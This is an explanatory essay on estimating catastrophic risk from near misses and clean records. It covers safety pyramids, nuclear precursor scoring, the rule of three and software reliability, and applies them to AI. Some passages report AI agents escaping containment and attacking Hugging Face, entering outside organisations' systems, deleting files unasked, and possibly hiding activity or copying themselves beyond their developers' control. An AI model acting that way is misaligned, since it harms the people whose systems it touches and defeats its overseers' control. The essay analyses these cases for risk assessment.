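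The negative correlations may be noise, so they do not show that incidents make an airline safer. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), which Barnett wrote with Alexander Wang, counts only 15 accidents with passenger deaths among the large established carriers from 1987 to 1996. USAir had the worst record, with about five times the death risk of the others. But if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been a one in nine chance of some airline having as large a share of the losses. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. If the big airlines hardly differed in their true risk, no indicator could have ranked them. The correlations do show that a passenger could not have used incident rates to choose a safer airline.

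The trend over time is harder to dismiss. According to Barnett, the major domestic airlines reported twice as many incidents and accidents per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, yet a passenger's risk of death had fallen by two-thirds. Some of the doubling may have come from better reporting, but anyone who used the count to measure danger would still have wrongly concluded that flying was becoming less safe.

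Yorio and colleagues cite several other studies in which places with fewer reported minor accidents had more deaths. In most US states, a low rate of nonfatal injuries went with a high rate of fatal ones. Some researchers blame this pattern in construction on pressure to report few injuries, which may lead people to conceal risks. A company can leave a sprained wrist out of its records much more easily than a death, so a low count may be a sign that the company hides its accidents.

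### Serious injuries with different causes

Recent research on serious injuries tests the common-cause assumption. Krause's consultancy had noticed that its clients' overall injury rates were falling while their rates of serious and fatal injuries stayed level or rose. In *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, Krause (2010) used accident data from six large companies and concluded that about 80% of the less serious injuries had little potential to be serious. Serious injuries often had different causes, so he judged the pyramid useful for description but not for prediction. The consultancy advised companies on preventing serious injuries, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, though later research partly supports it.

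He lists the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, among disasters that followed years of low or improving injury rates. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and concluded that a plant's injury rates do not effectively predict its risk of a catastrophe. Recorded injuries are mostly things like falls and cuts, while refineries explode because flammable material escapes from equipment.

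*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024) examined the causes of 38 construction cases: 13 serious or fatal injuries, 13 minor injuries, and 12 near misses that could have been serious. Experts judged whether each of seven possible causes was present, without knowing how the case had ended. A direct control, meaning a safeguard that works even if the worker makes a mistake, was missing in all 13 serious cases but only one of the minor ones. The work plan was missing or ignored in 92% of the serious cases and 23% of the minor ones. The other five causes, including workers having grown used to the risk, did not clearly differ.

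The potentially serious near misses looked much like the serious injuries. None of the seven causes differed significantly between them, which suggests that companies can learn about deaths from the right kind of near miss. Earlier research, including a 2015 study by Martin and Black, had assumed this without testing it in construction. The evidence is still thin. With only 12 and 13 cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. For missing safeguards, there was no difference to find, because the researchers had defined these near misses as events with at least 1,500 joules of energy and no direct control. (An 80 kg person falling two metres has about that much energy.)

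Some research finds different causes for large and small accidents, but a study of British railways found consistent causes, according to Yorio and Moore. Linda Bellamy's 2015 analysis of about 23,000 serious accidents in the Netherlands may explain the disagreement. She found that frequent, less severe accidents reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. Even within a category, the causes appeared in different proportions. Among explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal accidents and 13% of the nonfatal ones.

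### How the total can fall while the risk rises

The mining data show how much the ratio varies between hazards. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, break down the 2000 to 2012 accidents by cause. Multiplying their percentages by the totals gives roughly these numbers:

| Cause | Near misses reported | Injuries costing work days | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof falls | 16,200 | 3,400 | 70 |
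| Trucks, conveyors and other powered haulage | 95 | 10,000 | 220 |
| Machinery | under 55 | 11,300 | 145 |
| Handling materials | under 55 | 33,600 | 10 or fewer |

Mines reported about 240 near misses for every death from a roof fall, but fewer than one for every two deaths from powered haulage, the largest cause of death. Trucks presumably came close to hitting miners many times, but mines don't have to report that. An inspector who relied on near misses would have watched the roofs closely and learned almost nothing about haulage. Injury counts would also have misled her, because handling materials caused a third of the injuries that led to lost work days but almost none of the deaths.

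A regulator who adds up incidents from several hazards can therefore misjudge whether the risk is rising or falling. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the tenants in the landlord's building burn themselves 200 times in a year and let gas escape unlit 50 times. A burn never causes an explosion, and each escape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. The landlord then fits new knobs that stay cool but are easier to knock open.

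| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Burns | 200 | 100 |
| Gas escapes | 50 | 75 |
| All incidents | 250 | 175 |
| Yearly risk of an explosion | 0.5% | 0.75% |

Incidents have fallen by 30%, but the risk of an explosion has risen by half. If the landlord assumed one fixed ratio for the whole building, he would calculate one explosion for every 50,000 incidents and estimate the new risk at 0.35%, less than half the true figure. The ratio of explosions to gas escapes has not changed, so he would have seen the risk rise if he had counted gas escapes separately.

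So the positive results from the mines do not contradict the refinery disaster. About three-quarters of the near misses in the mining data were roof and face falls (a face is the wall of coal or rock where miners dig), and these do kill people. A mine also tends to do much the same work each year, so its mix of hazards changes slowly and the total remains a reasonable guide. A refinery's injury rate, by contrast, comes almost entirely from hazards unrelated to explosions. The airline results are harder to explain this way, because Barnett's category of serious accidents already left out turbulence and accidents at the gate, yet it had the most negative correlation.

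Even for a single hazard, the ratio holds only while the safeguards stay the same. Most gas escapes in the building end harmlessly because someone smells the gas and opens a window. If the landlord sealed the windows to save heat, the number of escapes might not change, but each one would be more dangerous. If the chance of an explosion rose to 1 in 2,000 per escape, the same 50 escapes would create a yearly risk of 2.5% instead of 0.5%. The landlord could foresee this only by knowing what had been preventing explosions.

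### Which small AI failures to count

These results suggest that a small AI failure is evidence about a catastrophe if the catastrophe could start in the same way and would have to get past the same safeguards. If only some of the safeguards are the same, the failure is evidence only about those.

The escapes by AI agents in 2026 pass much of this test. The feared catastrophe is an agent that attacks systems people depend on and that its developer can no longer stop. It could start as the attack on Hugging Face did, with agents escaping containment. Further escapes would therefore be good evidence about how often containment fails, but much weaker evidence about the safeguards that come after it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI could presumably still switch its agents off. In the catastrophe, an agent might hide its activity or copy itself to computers outside its developer's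 control. Escapes by agents that did neither, however many there were, would not show how well anyone could detect or stop an agent that did.

Whether small failures to block help with weapons predict large ones depends on how a company builds its safeguards. Suppose a user gets round a chatbot's refusals and obtains instructions for making a simple poison. The feared catastrophe is someone obtaining similar help with a virus that could cause a pandemic. The failure on poisons is a warning about viruses if one filter covers both subjects, but it is weak evidence if the company guards biology with a separate and stricter filter. Growing and spreading a virus also takes laboratory skills that making a simple poison does not, so a regulator could not take the share of poison cases that end in an attack and apply it to viruses.

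An incident's severity can be a poor guide to what it shows about the risk of catastrophe. When Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, the harm was small and he recovered them. But an agent managing a hospital's or a power company's computers could also take a destructive step that nobody had asked for. The harm would then depend on whether those computers had equivalent protection, such as a backup that the agent could not delete. Claude put a teenager in real danger by inventing a mountain route, but a loss-of-control catastrophe would not start that way. If better training halved the number of invented facts while companies gave agents more power to delete and change things, total incidents could fall while the risk of catastrophe rose.

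The total number of incidents may still be worth watching, because a company that is careless about small failures may also be careless about large ones, even where the failures have nothing in common. Yorio and colleagues suggest something similar for mines, where earlier accidents may affect how much workers think safety matters. But a count of AI incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them and how many it admits to, and AI companies may differ enough in these respects to hide any difference in carelessness.

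A regulator could avoid this problem by checking the barriers directly. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, tried this at American and Canadian utility and construction firms. Trained observers visited work sites and recorded what share of the high-energy hazards had a direct control, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The average was 54%. Each additional percentage point was associated with 3% fewer serious and fatal injuries over the following four months. This is a correlation over a short period. Firms with better safety briefings also recorded more serious injuries, not fewer, though Bayona and colleagues think those firms may report injuries more fully.

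An inspector could sample test runs of AI agents and record how often the containment, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms were working. She would not have to wait for an agent to escape, and a company could not improve its score by reporting fewer incidents. Nobody has yet shown that such a score predicts AI incidents, which is the kind of link the construction study tried to show for injuries.

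## Estimating the chance of catastrophe from near misses

The landlord's file lacks the *conditional probability of catastrophe*, the chance that a given gas escape would have become an explosion. To estimate it, he could list the safeguards between an escape and an explosion, work out how often each one fails, and multiply those rates. Or he could ignore the safeguards, measure how much gas escaped each time, and use the pattern to estimate how often a dangerous amount would escape. Nuclear regulators have used the first method since 1979. Road engineers, banks and, recently, AI researchers have used versions of the second.

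### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each near miss at a nuclear plant came to core damage. Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt.

The process starts with reports that plants must file by law, for instance when a safety system fails. Sattison, who worked on the programme's models, calls compliance "virtually absolute" in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) and attributes this to the inspectors the NRC keeps at every plant and to the severe penalties. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screeners compared them with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside electricity or an emergency shutdown with complications, and set aside 141.

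An analyst then places each remaining event on an *event tree*, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at every safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a plant loses its outside electricity. It has two backup generators, and each fails one time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a few hours of battery power in which to restore electricity, and one time in ten they don't manage it. If these failures are independent, the chance that the power cut leads to core damage is

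1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 25,000

The analyst sets the failure probability to 1 for any safeguard that failed on the day and leaves the others at their usual probabilities, even if they worked. If one generator was already broken when the power went out, its failure probability goes from 1/50 to 1, and the overall chance rises 50-fold, to 1 in 500.

In some near misses, a safeguard breaks but is not needed before it is repaired. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, a broken connector disabled a backup generator for 198 days, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) puts the added risk at 6 in a million.

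The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor as an event with a score of at least one in a million. A precursor that scores at least one in a thousand is "significant", and the NRC must report it to Congress. Some events that shut down the reactor count only if they score at least as high as a complete loss of the normal cooling-water supply would at the same plant. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana in 2024 scored 6 in a million but did not count, because the threshold there was 18 in a million. The NRC identified ten precursors that year, nine from the reports and one from an inspection after a generator failure for which the plant had filed no report.

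To get a rate for the whole industry, the NRC adds up the scores and divides by the number of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), covered 1969 to 1979. It identified 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports and estimated 2.3 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 435 or so. For 1980 and 1981, after the NRC had ordered many changes to the plants, the estimate was one per 6,250 reactor-years. Sattison explains that precursors had become less dangerous but no rarer.

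Two of the 74 precursors the NRC identified between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Without those two reports, the estimate would have been almost two-thirds lower, even though the NRC would still have had 97% of the precursors.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off the water to one of the two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times to release it. The valve then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. An operator shut the reactor down, but the gauge for the pressurizer, a tank at the top of the cooling system, rose to its maximum, as if there were too much water. According to the NRC's analysis sheet, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*,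 the operator took about 25 minutes to realise that the valve was stuck and to close another one behind it.

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater and its relief valve stuck open. The event started "almost exactly" like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977, according to the editor's note to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* by Derivan, who was the Davis-Besse shift supervisor at the time. At Three Mile Island the operators trusted the gauge and cut back the emergency cooling. They left the valve behind the stuck one open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. Davis-Besse had been running at about 9% of full power and Three Mile Island at close to full power, so the Davis-Besse core gave off much less heat.

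The programme later gave the Davis-Besse event a score of one in a thousand, the lowest that counts as significant. Dozens of events from the 1970s scored as high or higher. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama scored 4 in 10, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California scored 3 in 10. If the NRC had known these scores in 1978 and investigated the highest-scoring events first, Davis-Besse would have been near the bottom of the list.

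The accident at Three Mile Island does not prove that the score of one in a thousand was wrong, since unlikely things do happen. But the score depends on how likely operators were to leave the valve open, and a misleading gauge made that more likely. According to the analysis sheet, the leading risk study of the time also did not cover the type of control system that sent the false signal. Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not heard about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. A plain description of what had happened there, sent to every plant with a similar reactor, would have been a better warning than the score.

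### Why the total can be wrong

Adding up the scores tends to overstate the risk, because the sum can count the same route to an accident more than once. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a plant loses outside power once in ten years, that its only generator is broken 1% of the time, and that the core melts if both happen together. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or one accident in 1,000 years. In 100 plants over one year, an analyst would see:

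- 10 power cuts, each with a 1% chance that the generator was broken, for a total of 0.1;
- generators broken for 365 days in all, during which she should expect 0.1 power cuts, for another 0.1.

The sum is 0.2 accidents in 100 reactor-years, or one in 500, which is twice the true rate. Each half is a correct estimate by itself, so she should use only one. A longer chain of safeguards gives her more ways to double-count the same risk.

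Vicki Bier worked on estimators meant to improve on the simple sum, as did Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares several of these estimators on the reports from 1990 to 1993, and *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) compares them in simulations.

Other errors make the total too low. Most of the NRC's plant models do not include fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. The event with the highest score on the NRC's list, Browns Ferry, was a fire. The models did not include earthquakes at every plant until December 2017.

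The estimate also describes the past. According to a review of the 1982 study on file with the NRC, the study's failure rates are averages for all reactors of both main designs over 11 years. Plants fix what went wrong, so next year's reactors will differ somewhat from those that produced the precursors. American plants operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years between 1980 and 2024 without another core damage accident. At the rate estimated for 1969 to 1979, there should have been about nine, and at the rate for 1980 and 1981, fewer than one. So the first estimate was too high as a forecast, either because the method overstated the risk or because the plants became safer.

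## Interpreting a record with no serious incidents

Like the nuclear plants since 1980, AI developers have a clean record: millions of people have used their models without a catastrophe. An analyst can judge how reassuring such a record is by estimating how high the true rate of catastrophes could have been before a clean record would be surprising.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each use of a system has the same small chance *p* of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *N* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate at which a clean record would not be surprising is therefore the one that solves

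(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is almost exactly *e* to the power of −*pN*, and *e*⁻³ is 0.0498. So *pN* must be about 3, and

upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ *N*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this *rule of three* to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without a particular complication. If none of a surgeon's first 100 patients had the complication, the surgeon still cannot rule out a 3% risk. *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* (Aronson) applies the rule to drug trials. A side effect that never appeared among 1,000 patients could still affect up to 0.3% of the people who take the drug later.

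The nuclear plants had 4,000 clean reactor-years, so the upper limit on their accident rate is 3 in 4,000, or one accident per 1,333 reactor-years. With about 90 reactors running, that would be one accident about every 15 years. The NRC's later estimate of one per 6,250 reactor-years fits the clean record, but so does a rate several times higher.

The limit is the highest rate that fits the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Adding several limits together can therefore give a total that is far too high. Suppose that ten kinds of accident have never happened in *N* uses. Their separate limits of 3/*N* add up to 30/*N*, but the limit for all ten kinds together is still 3/*N*, because none of them has happened in *N* uses. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way when analysts combine such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors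 in Zero Numerator Problems* advises analysts to be "candid" instead of conservative, and to start from everything they know about the risk.

### Adding the missing reports

The rule assumes that someone would have heard about a failure. If only a share *r* of failures reach the regulator, the chance that a use leads to a failure he hears about is *p* × *r*. His silence limits that product to 3/*N*, so the limit on the failure rate itself is

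upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ (*r* × *N*)

With a million uses and no reports, the limit depends heavily on the reporting rate:

| Reporting rate | Upper limit per million uses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 6% (median drug study) | 50 |
| 1% | 300 |

If 6% of serious incidents are reported, a million uses with no reported incident are as much evidence of safety as 60,000 closely watched uses with no incident. Reporting rates differ so much between kinds of event that a careful regulator would use the lowest rate they find plausible for the event in question.

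Even this formula fails if all the failures happen inside one company that decides once whether to disclose them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company would disclose. Then there is at least a 10% chance that the regulator hears nothing, however often the system fails. No failure rate would bring that chance down to 5%, so he can't set a 95% limit. He would need to be more than 95% sure that the company would tell him, or have a second source, such as victims or inspectors.

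### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars are an easier case, because a fatal crash seldom goes unreported. Americans suffer about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher, according to the summary in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 deaths in 275 million miles is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

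Safe cars could easily have a fatal crash within 275 million miles. Cars as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so they would have only a 5% chance of having none. Cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and cars ten times as safe a 74% chance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a hundred cars each driving 220,000 miles a year.

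In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) defends the reasoning behind the 8.8-billion-mile figure and notes that it assumes the car and the pattern of driving don't change. The critic he answers objects to the number of cars assumed, because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. Popular AI models can build up a record even faster, since they can handle more sessions in a day than a test fleet could drive miles in a year.

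Heavier use of a system shortens the time needed to measure its risk per mile or per session. But for a catastrophe, people mostly care about the risk per year, and heavier use does not shorten the time needed to measure that. A larger fleet of vehicles collects clean miles faster, but it also drives more miles in which a catastrophe could happen. If use is steady, *t* years without a catastrophe put the 95% upper limit at 3/*t* catastrophes a year, whether the system handles a thousand sessions a day or a billion. Showing in this way that an AI catastrophe will happen less than once a century would take 300 clean years.

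If use is growing, the limit falls more slowly or not at all. Suppose the number of sessions doubles every year. Next year will then have about as many sessions as all the years so far. If the clean record is compatible with a rate that would have produced three catastrophes on average by now, the same rate would produce about three next year. The limit stays at about three a year for as long as the doubling continues. Nobody thinks three a year is realistic, but the reasons for expecting fewer have to come from something other than the clean record.

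### What a new version does to the count

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out what someone with no other information should believe about a program that has never failed. If it has run for a time *t₀*, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*)

Judging only by its record, the program has an even chance of another 90 clean days after the first 90, and about a 20% chance of another clean year. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. On the same reasoning, an even chance of a billion clean hours requires a record of a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance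 of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years to see one failure.

Engineers can test a metal part under more strain than it will meet in service and then expect it to hold up in normal use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this seldom works for software, because a program usually fails when an unusual combination of inputs reaches a mistake in its design. Many such mistakes stay hidden for a long time. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

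Repairing a fault can introduce another, possibly worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident about a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Strictly speaking, then, the count of failure-free uses restarts at zero with every change to the software. Most people would give a new version some credit for the old one's record, but it is hard to say how much.

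Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that an assessor can overestimate the reliability of new software even when he is certain it is no worse than the version it replaces. Suppose (with invented numbers) he thought the old version failed either once in 10 uses or once in 1,000, with equal chances, and the new version passes 100 tests. If he applies the same beliefs to the new version, the 100 passes practically rule out one failure in 10, and he predicts about one in 1,000. But the developers may have turned a fault that showed up once in 10 uses into one that shows up once in 100. A program with that fault has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, so he can't dismiss it, and his prediction should be about one failure in 280 uses. That is more than three times the rate he predicted, because the improvement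 could have made the fault rare enough for his tests to miss.

An assessor who is not quite certain that the new version is as safe as the old one is in a worse position. Suppose he knows that the old version fails once in a million uses and is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. If he has no idea how bad the new version would be if he were wrong, he can't rule out that it would always fail. The failure rate he should expect could then be as high as about one in 100. Testing the new version would quickly lower this figure, but the reduction would come entirely from the new tests.

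AI companies replace their leading models every few months. Suppose a company has released four models in a year, each in use for three months, and none has caused a catastrophe. If all twelve months count in full, the upper limit on the rate is 3 catastrophes a year. If only the current model's three months count, it is 12. Counting each earlier month as a tenth of a month gives 3.9 months of evidence and a limit of about 9. Companies also change how existing models are used by giving them new tools and new kinds of work.

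A company could instead argue that its methods have produced only safe models so far, so the next one will probably be safe too. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* earlier products met the standard, and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. They think this estimate is, if anything, too optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other.

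The number of uses can also mislead if the uses are not independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Suppose that a million agent sessions come in 10,000 runs of 100, and that the sessions in a run either all go wrong or all go right. The company then has only 10,000 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million.

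Safety engineers have mostly dealt with these limits by not relying on the software alone. Guidelines for British nuclear plants, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower risk must therefore have separate protection, such as a simple mechanical shutdown system, which engineers may be able to test more thoroughly than a complex program.

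### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to a failure that someone has thought of and is watching for. To estimate how much remains undiscovered, an analyst can use a method that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a regulator has 200 reports of failures by AI agents and has sorted them into kinds. He takes out one report at a time and checks whether any of the other 199 describes the same kind of failure. For 14 reports, none does. In 14 cases out of 200, then, a report would have been news to someone who had read all the others. The *Good-Turing estimate* is that the next report has about the same chance of being a new kind:

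14 ÷ 200 = 7%

The regulator can estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of reports. If he has many one-off reports, he is still discovering how agents fail, but if nearly every report resembles several others, most of the reports he receives next will be of familiar kinds.

Marcel Böhme applied this method to software testing in *STADS* (2018). In fuzzing, a tool runs a program on millions of randomly generated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Böhme sorts these inputs into species, as a biologist sorts trapped animals, according to which parts of the program they cause to run. Suppose a tester has tried 10 million inputs without a crash, and 50 species have turned up exactly once. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is about 50 in 10 million, or 5 in a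 million. An input that triggered an undiscovered bug would usually also be the first of its species, so 5 in a million is a rough ceiling on the chance that the next input finds a bug.

The estimate holds only if the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Many fuzzing tools break this condition by generating more inputs like those that recently reached new parts of the program. Böhme and two colleagues examined the resulting bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). The bias is likely to be much larger for AI agents. If companies gave their agents access to bank accounts next month, the 7% estimated from this month's reports would be of little use for predicting later failures.

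The regulator's estimate has other weaknesses. It is the chance that the next report will describe a new kind of failure, so it leaves out kinds of failure that nobody reports and doesn't distinguish a trivial fault from a disaster. It also depends on how finely he sorts the reports. Almost every report becomes unique if he puts "deleted a professor's lecture notes" and "deleted a company's invoices" in separate categories, while nothing is new if he puts everything under "agent did something wrong". If he counted the attack on Hugging Face as 700 events, one for each agent that joined in, he would have about 900 reports and the estimate would fall from 7% to 1.6%, although he would know no more about how agents fail. He should fix the categories and the definition of one event in advance, and use the estimate mainly to compare one period with the next.

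### Records that only survivors can read

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below about one in 67,000. But if an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to do the calculation. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that, for this reason, estimates of such risks based on the historical record tend to be too low.

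Suppose that over some period asteroids hit 50 of 100 inhabited planets, and nine hits in ten kill everyone. Five of the planets that were hit still have inhabitants, as do the 50 that were missed. Historians on these 55 planets compare records and find that asteroids hit five of them, or 9%, when the true rate was 50%. The error is larger for deadlier events. If every hit killed everyone, the survivors would find no hits, however common they were.

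The main objection is that survivors can treat their own survival as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, people on a planet that no deadly asteroid has hit can reason that they would be less likely to exist if such asteroids were common.

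Suppose the inhabitants of an untouched planet want to know whether asteroids hit half of all planets or only 1%, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving a hit. A planet has a 50% chance of being alive and untouched in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so their record favours the lower rate by about two to one. If they take their survival as given, the chances become 91% and 99.9%, and the record favours the lower rate by only 1.1 to one. Researchers dispute which calculation is right. Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) defends the first, arguing that there is no selection bias of the kind Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom describe. For asteroids, the Moon's craters offer a way round the dispute, because they record impacts in a place where nobody had to survive.

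The dispute doesn't matter for most of the AI catastrophes in this reference, because billions of people would survive a disaster that killed 50 people or cost $1 billion and could read about it. The effect is serious only for events that would kill nearly everyone, and even then only for the event itself, since people would survive its precursors.

A developer that caused a disaster might go bankrupt, and someone who later compared only the remaining developers' records would find no serious incidents. A regulator can prevent this error by keeping the records of companies that have closed.

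### Near misses as reassurance

A record with no serious incidents usually contains some near misses, and people often interpret them as a sign that the system is safe. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a manager who had run an unmanned space mission. They all read about the same decisions, but some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that it succeeded only because luck had prevented a problem from doing damage. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

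In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might damage it. Those who learned that rovers had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, even though everyone had the same information about the chance of damage. Learning about the earlier successes seems to have made the risk feel smaller.

People respond differently to a near miss depending on how it is described. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later studied how people prepare for hurricanes. People took fewer precautions if they thought of an earlier storm as a disaster they had escaped, and more if their attention was drawn to how nearly it had harmed them. Someone writing an incident report could therefore state what would have happened if the last safeguard had also failed.

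People are partly right to find a harmless near miss reassuring. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the landlord thinks a gas escape has either a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion, and considers both equally likely. He then learns of 50 escapes that all ended harmlessly. The chance of this is 61% if the higher figure is right and 99.5% if the lower one is, so he should now think the higher figure is only 38% likely to be right, down from 50%. His estimate of the chance that an escape causes an explosion falls by about a quarter.

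His mistake would be to stop there. If he had expected only five escapes a year, he has also learned that they are ten times as common as he thought:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes expected per year | 5 | 50 |
| Estimated chance that an escape causes an explosion | 0.51% | 0.38% |
| Explosions expected per year | 0.025 | 0.19 |

The 50 harmless escapes should raise his estimate of the risk more than sevenfold. The harmless outcomes would lower it only if he had already expected about that many escapes.

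None of the known cases in which AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026 led to a catastrophe, but there were only dozens of them, so that record can't rule out a fairly high chance of catastrophe per escape. If there were 36, the rule of three would give an upper limit on that chance of 3 in 36, or about 8%, and only for similar escapes. Anyone who had expected such escapes to be very rare should have raised their estimate of the risk.

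### Clean records in developers' risk reports

Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by inserting weaknesses into important software. It rates this risk "very low but not negligible", based mainly on tests of the model, limits to its abilities, and monitoring.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the overall rating but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. They wrote that they would have been less confident if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

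By the rule of three, four weeks without a catastrophe show only that the rate is likely below 39 a year, which is nearly worthless as direct evidence about catastrophes. METR makes the more modest and defensible claim that a model that often misbehaved badly, or had a startling new ability, would probably show it within weeks when very large numbers of people were using it. The weeks of use are therefore good evidence against frequent, visible trouble, but weak evidence about rare failures and weaker still about a model that hides its aims. METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

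The reviewers were stricter about using the records of earlier models. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR concluded from non-public details of the training, and from its own uncertain measurements, that the two models differed too much for the older one's behaviour to provide strong assurance. It asked for experiments showing that changes of this size had not altered a model's behaviour in the past. METR classed its objection as minor because Anthropic's conclusion did not depend on the comparison. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same question of similarity in 1993, and there is still no accepted way to measure similarity.

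Anthropic has made such arguments since at least its 2025 pilot report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company applied its assessment to future models within a specified range. In its 2026 review, METR asked that the range also require that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. If one did, a clean record at Anthropic would cover a different pattern of use from that developer's.

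Later in 2026, two of the records behind such judgements turned out to be worse than they had looked. Claude models began entering outside organisations' systems in April, but Anthropic disclosed this only at the end of July, so anyone who reviewed Claude's public record in May or June would have found no sign of it. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It cited the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low.

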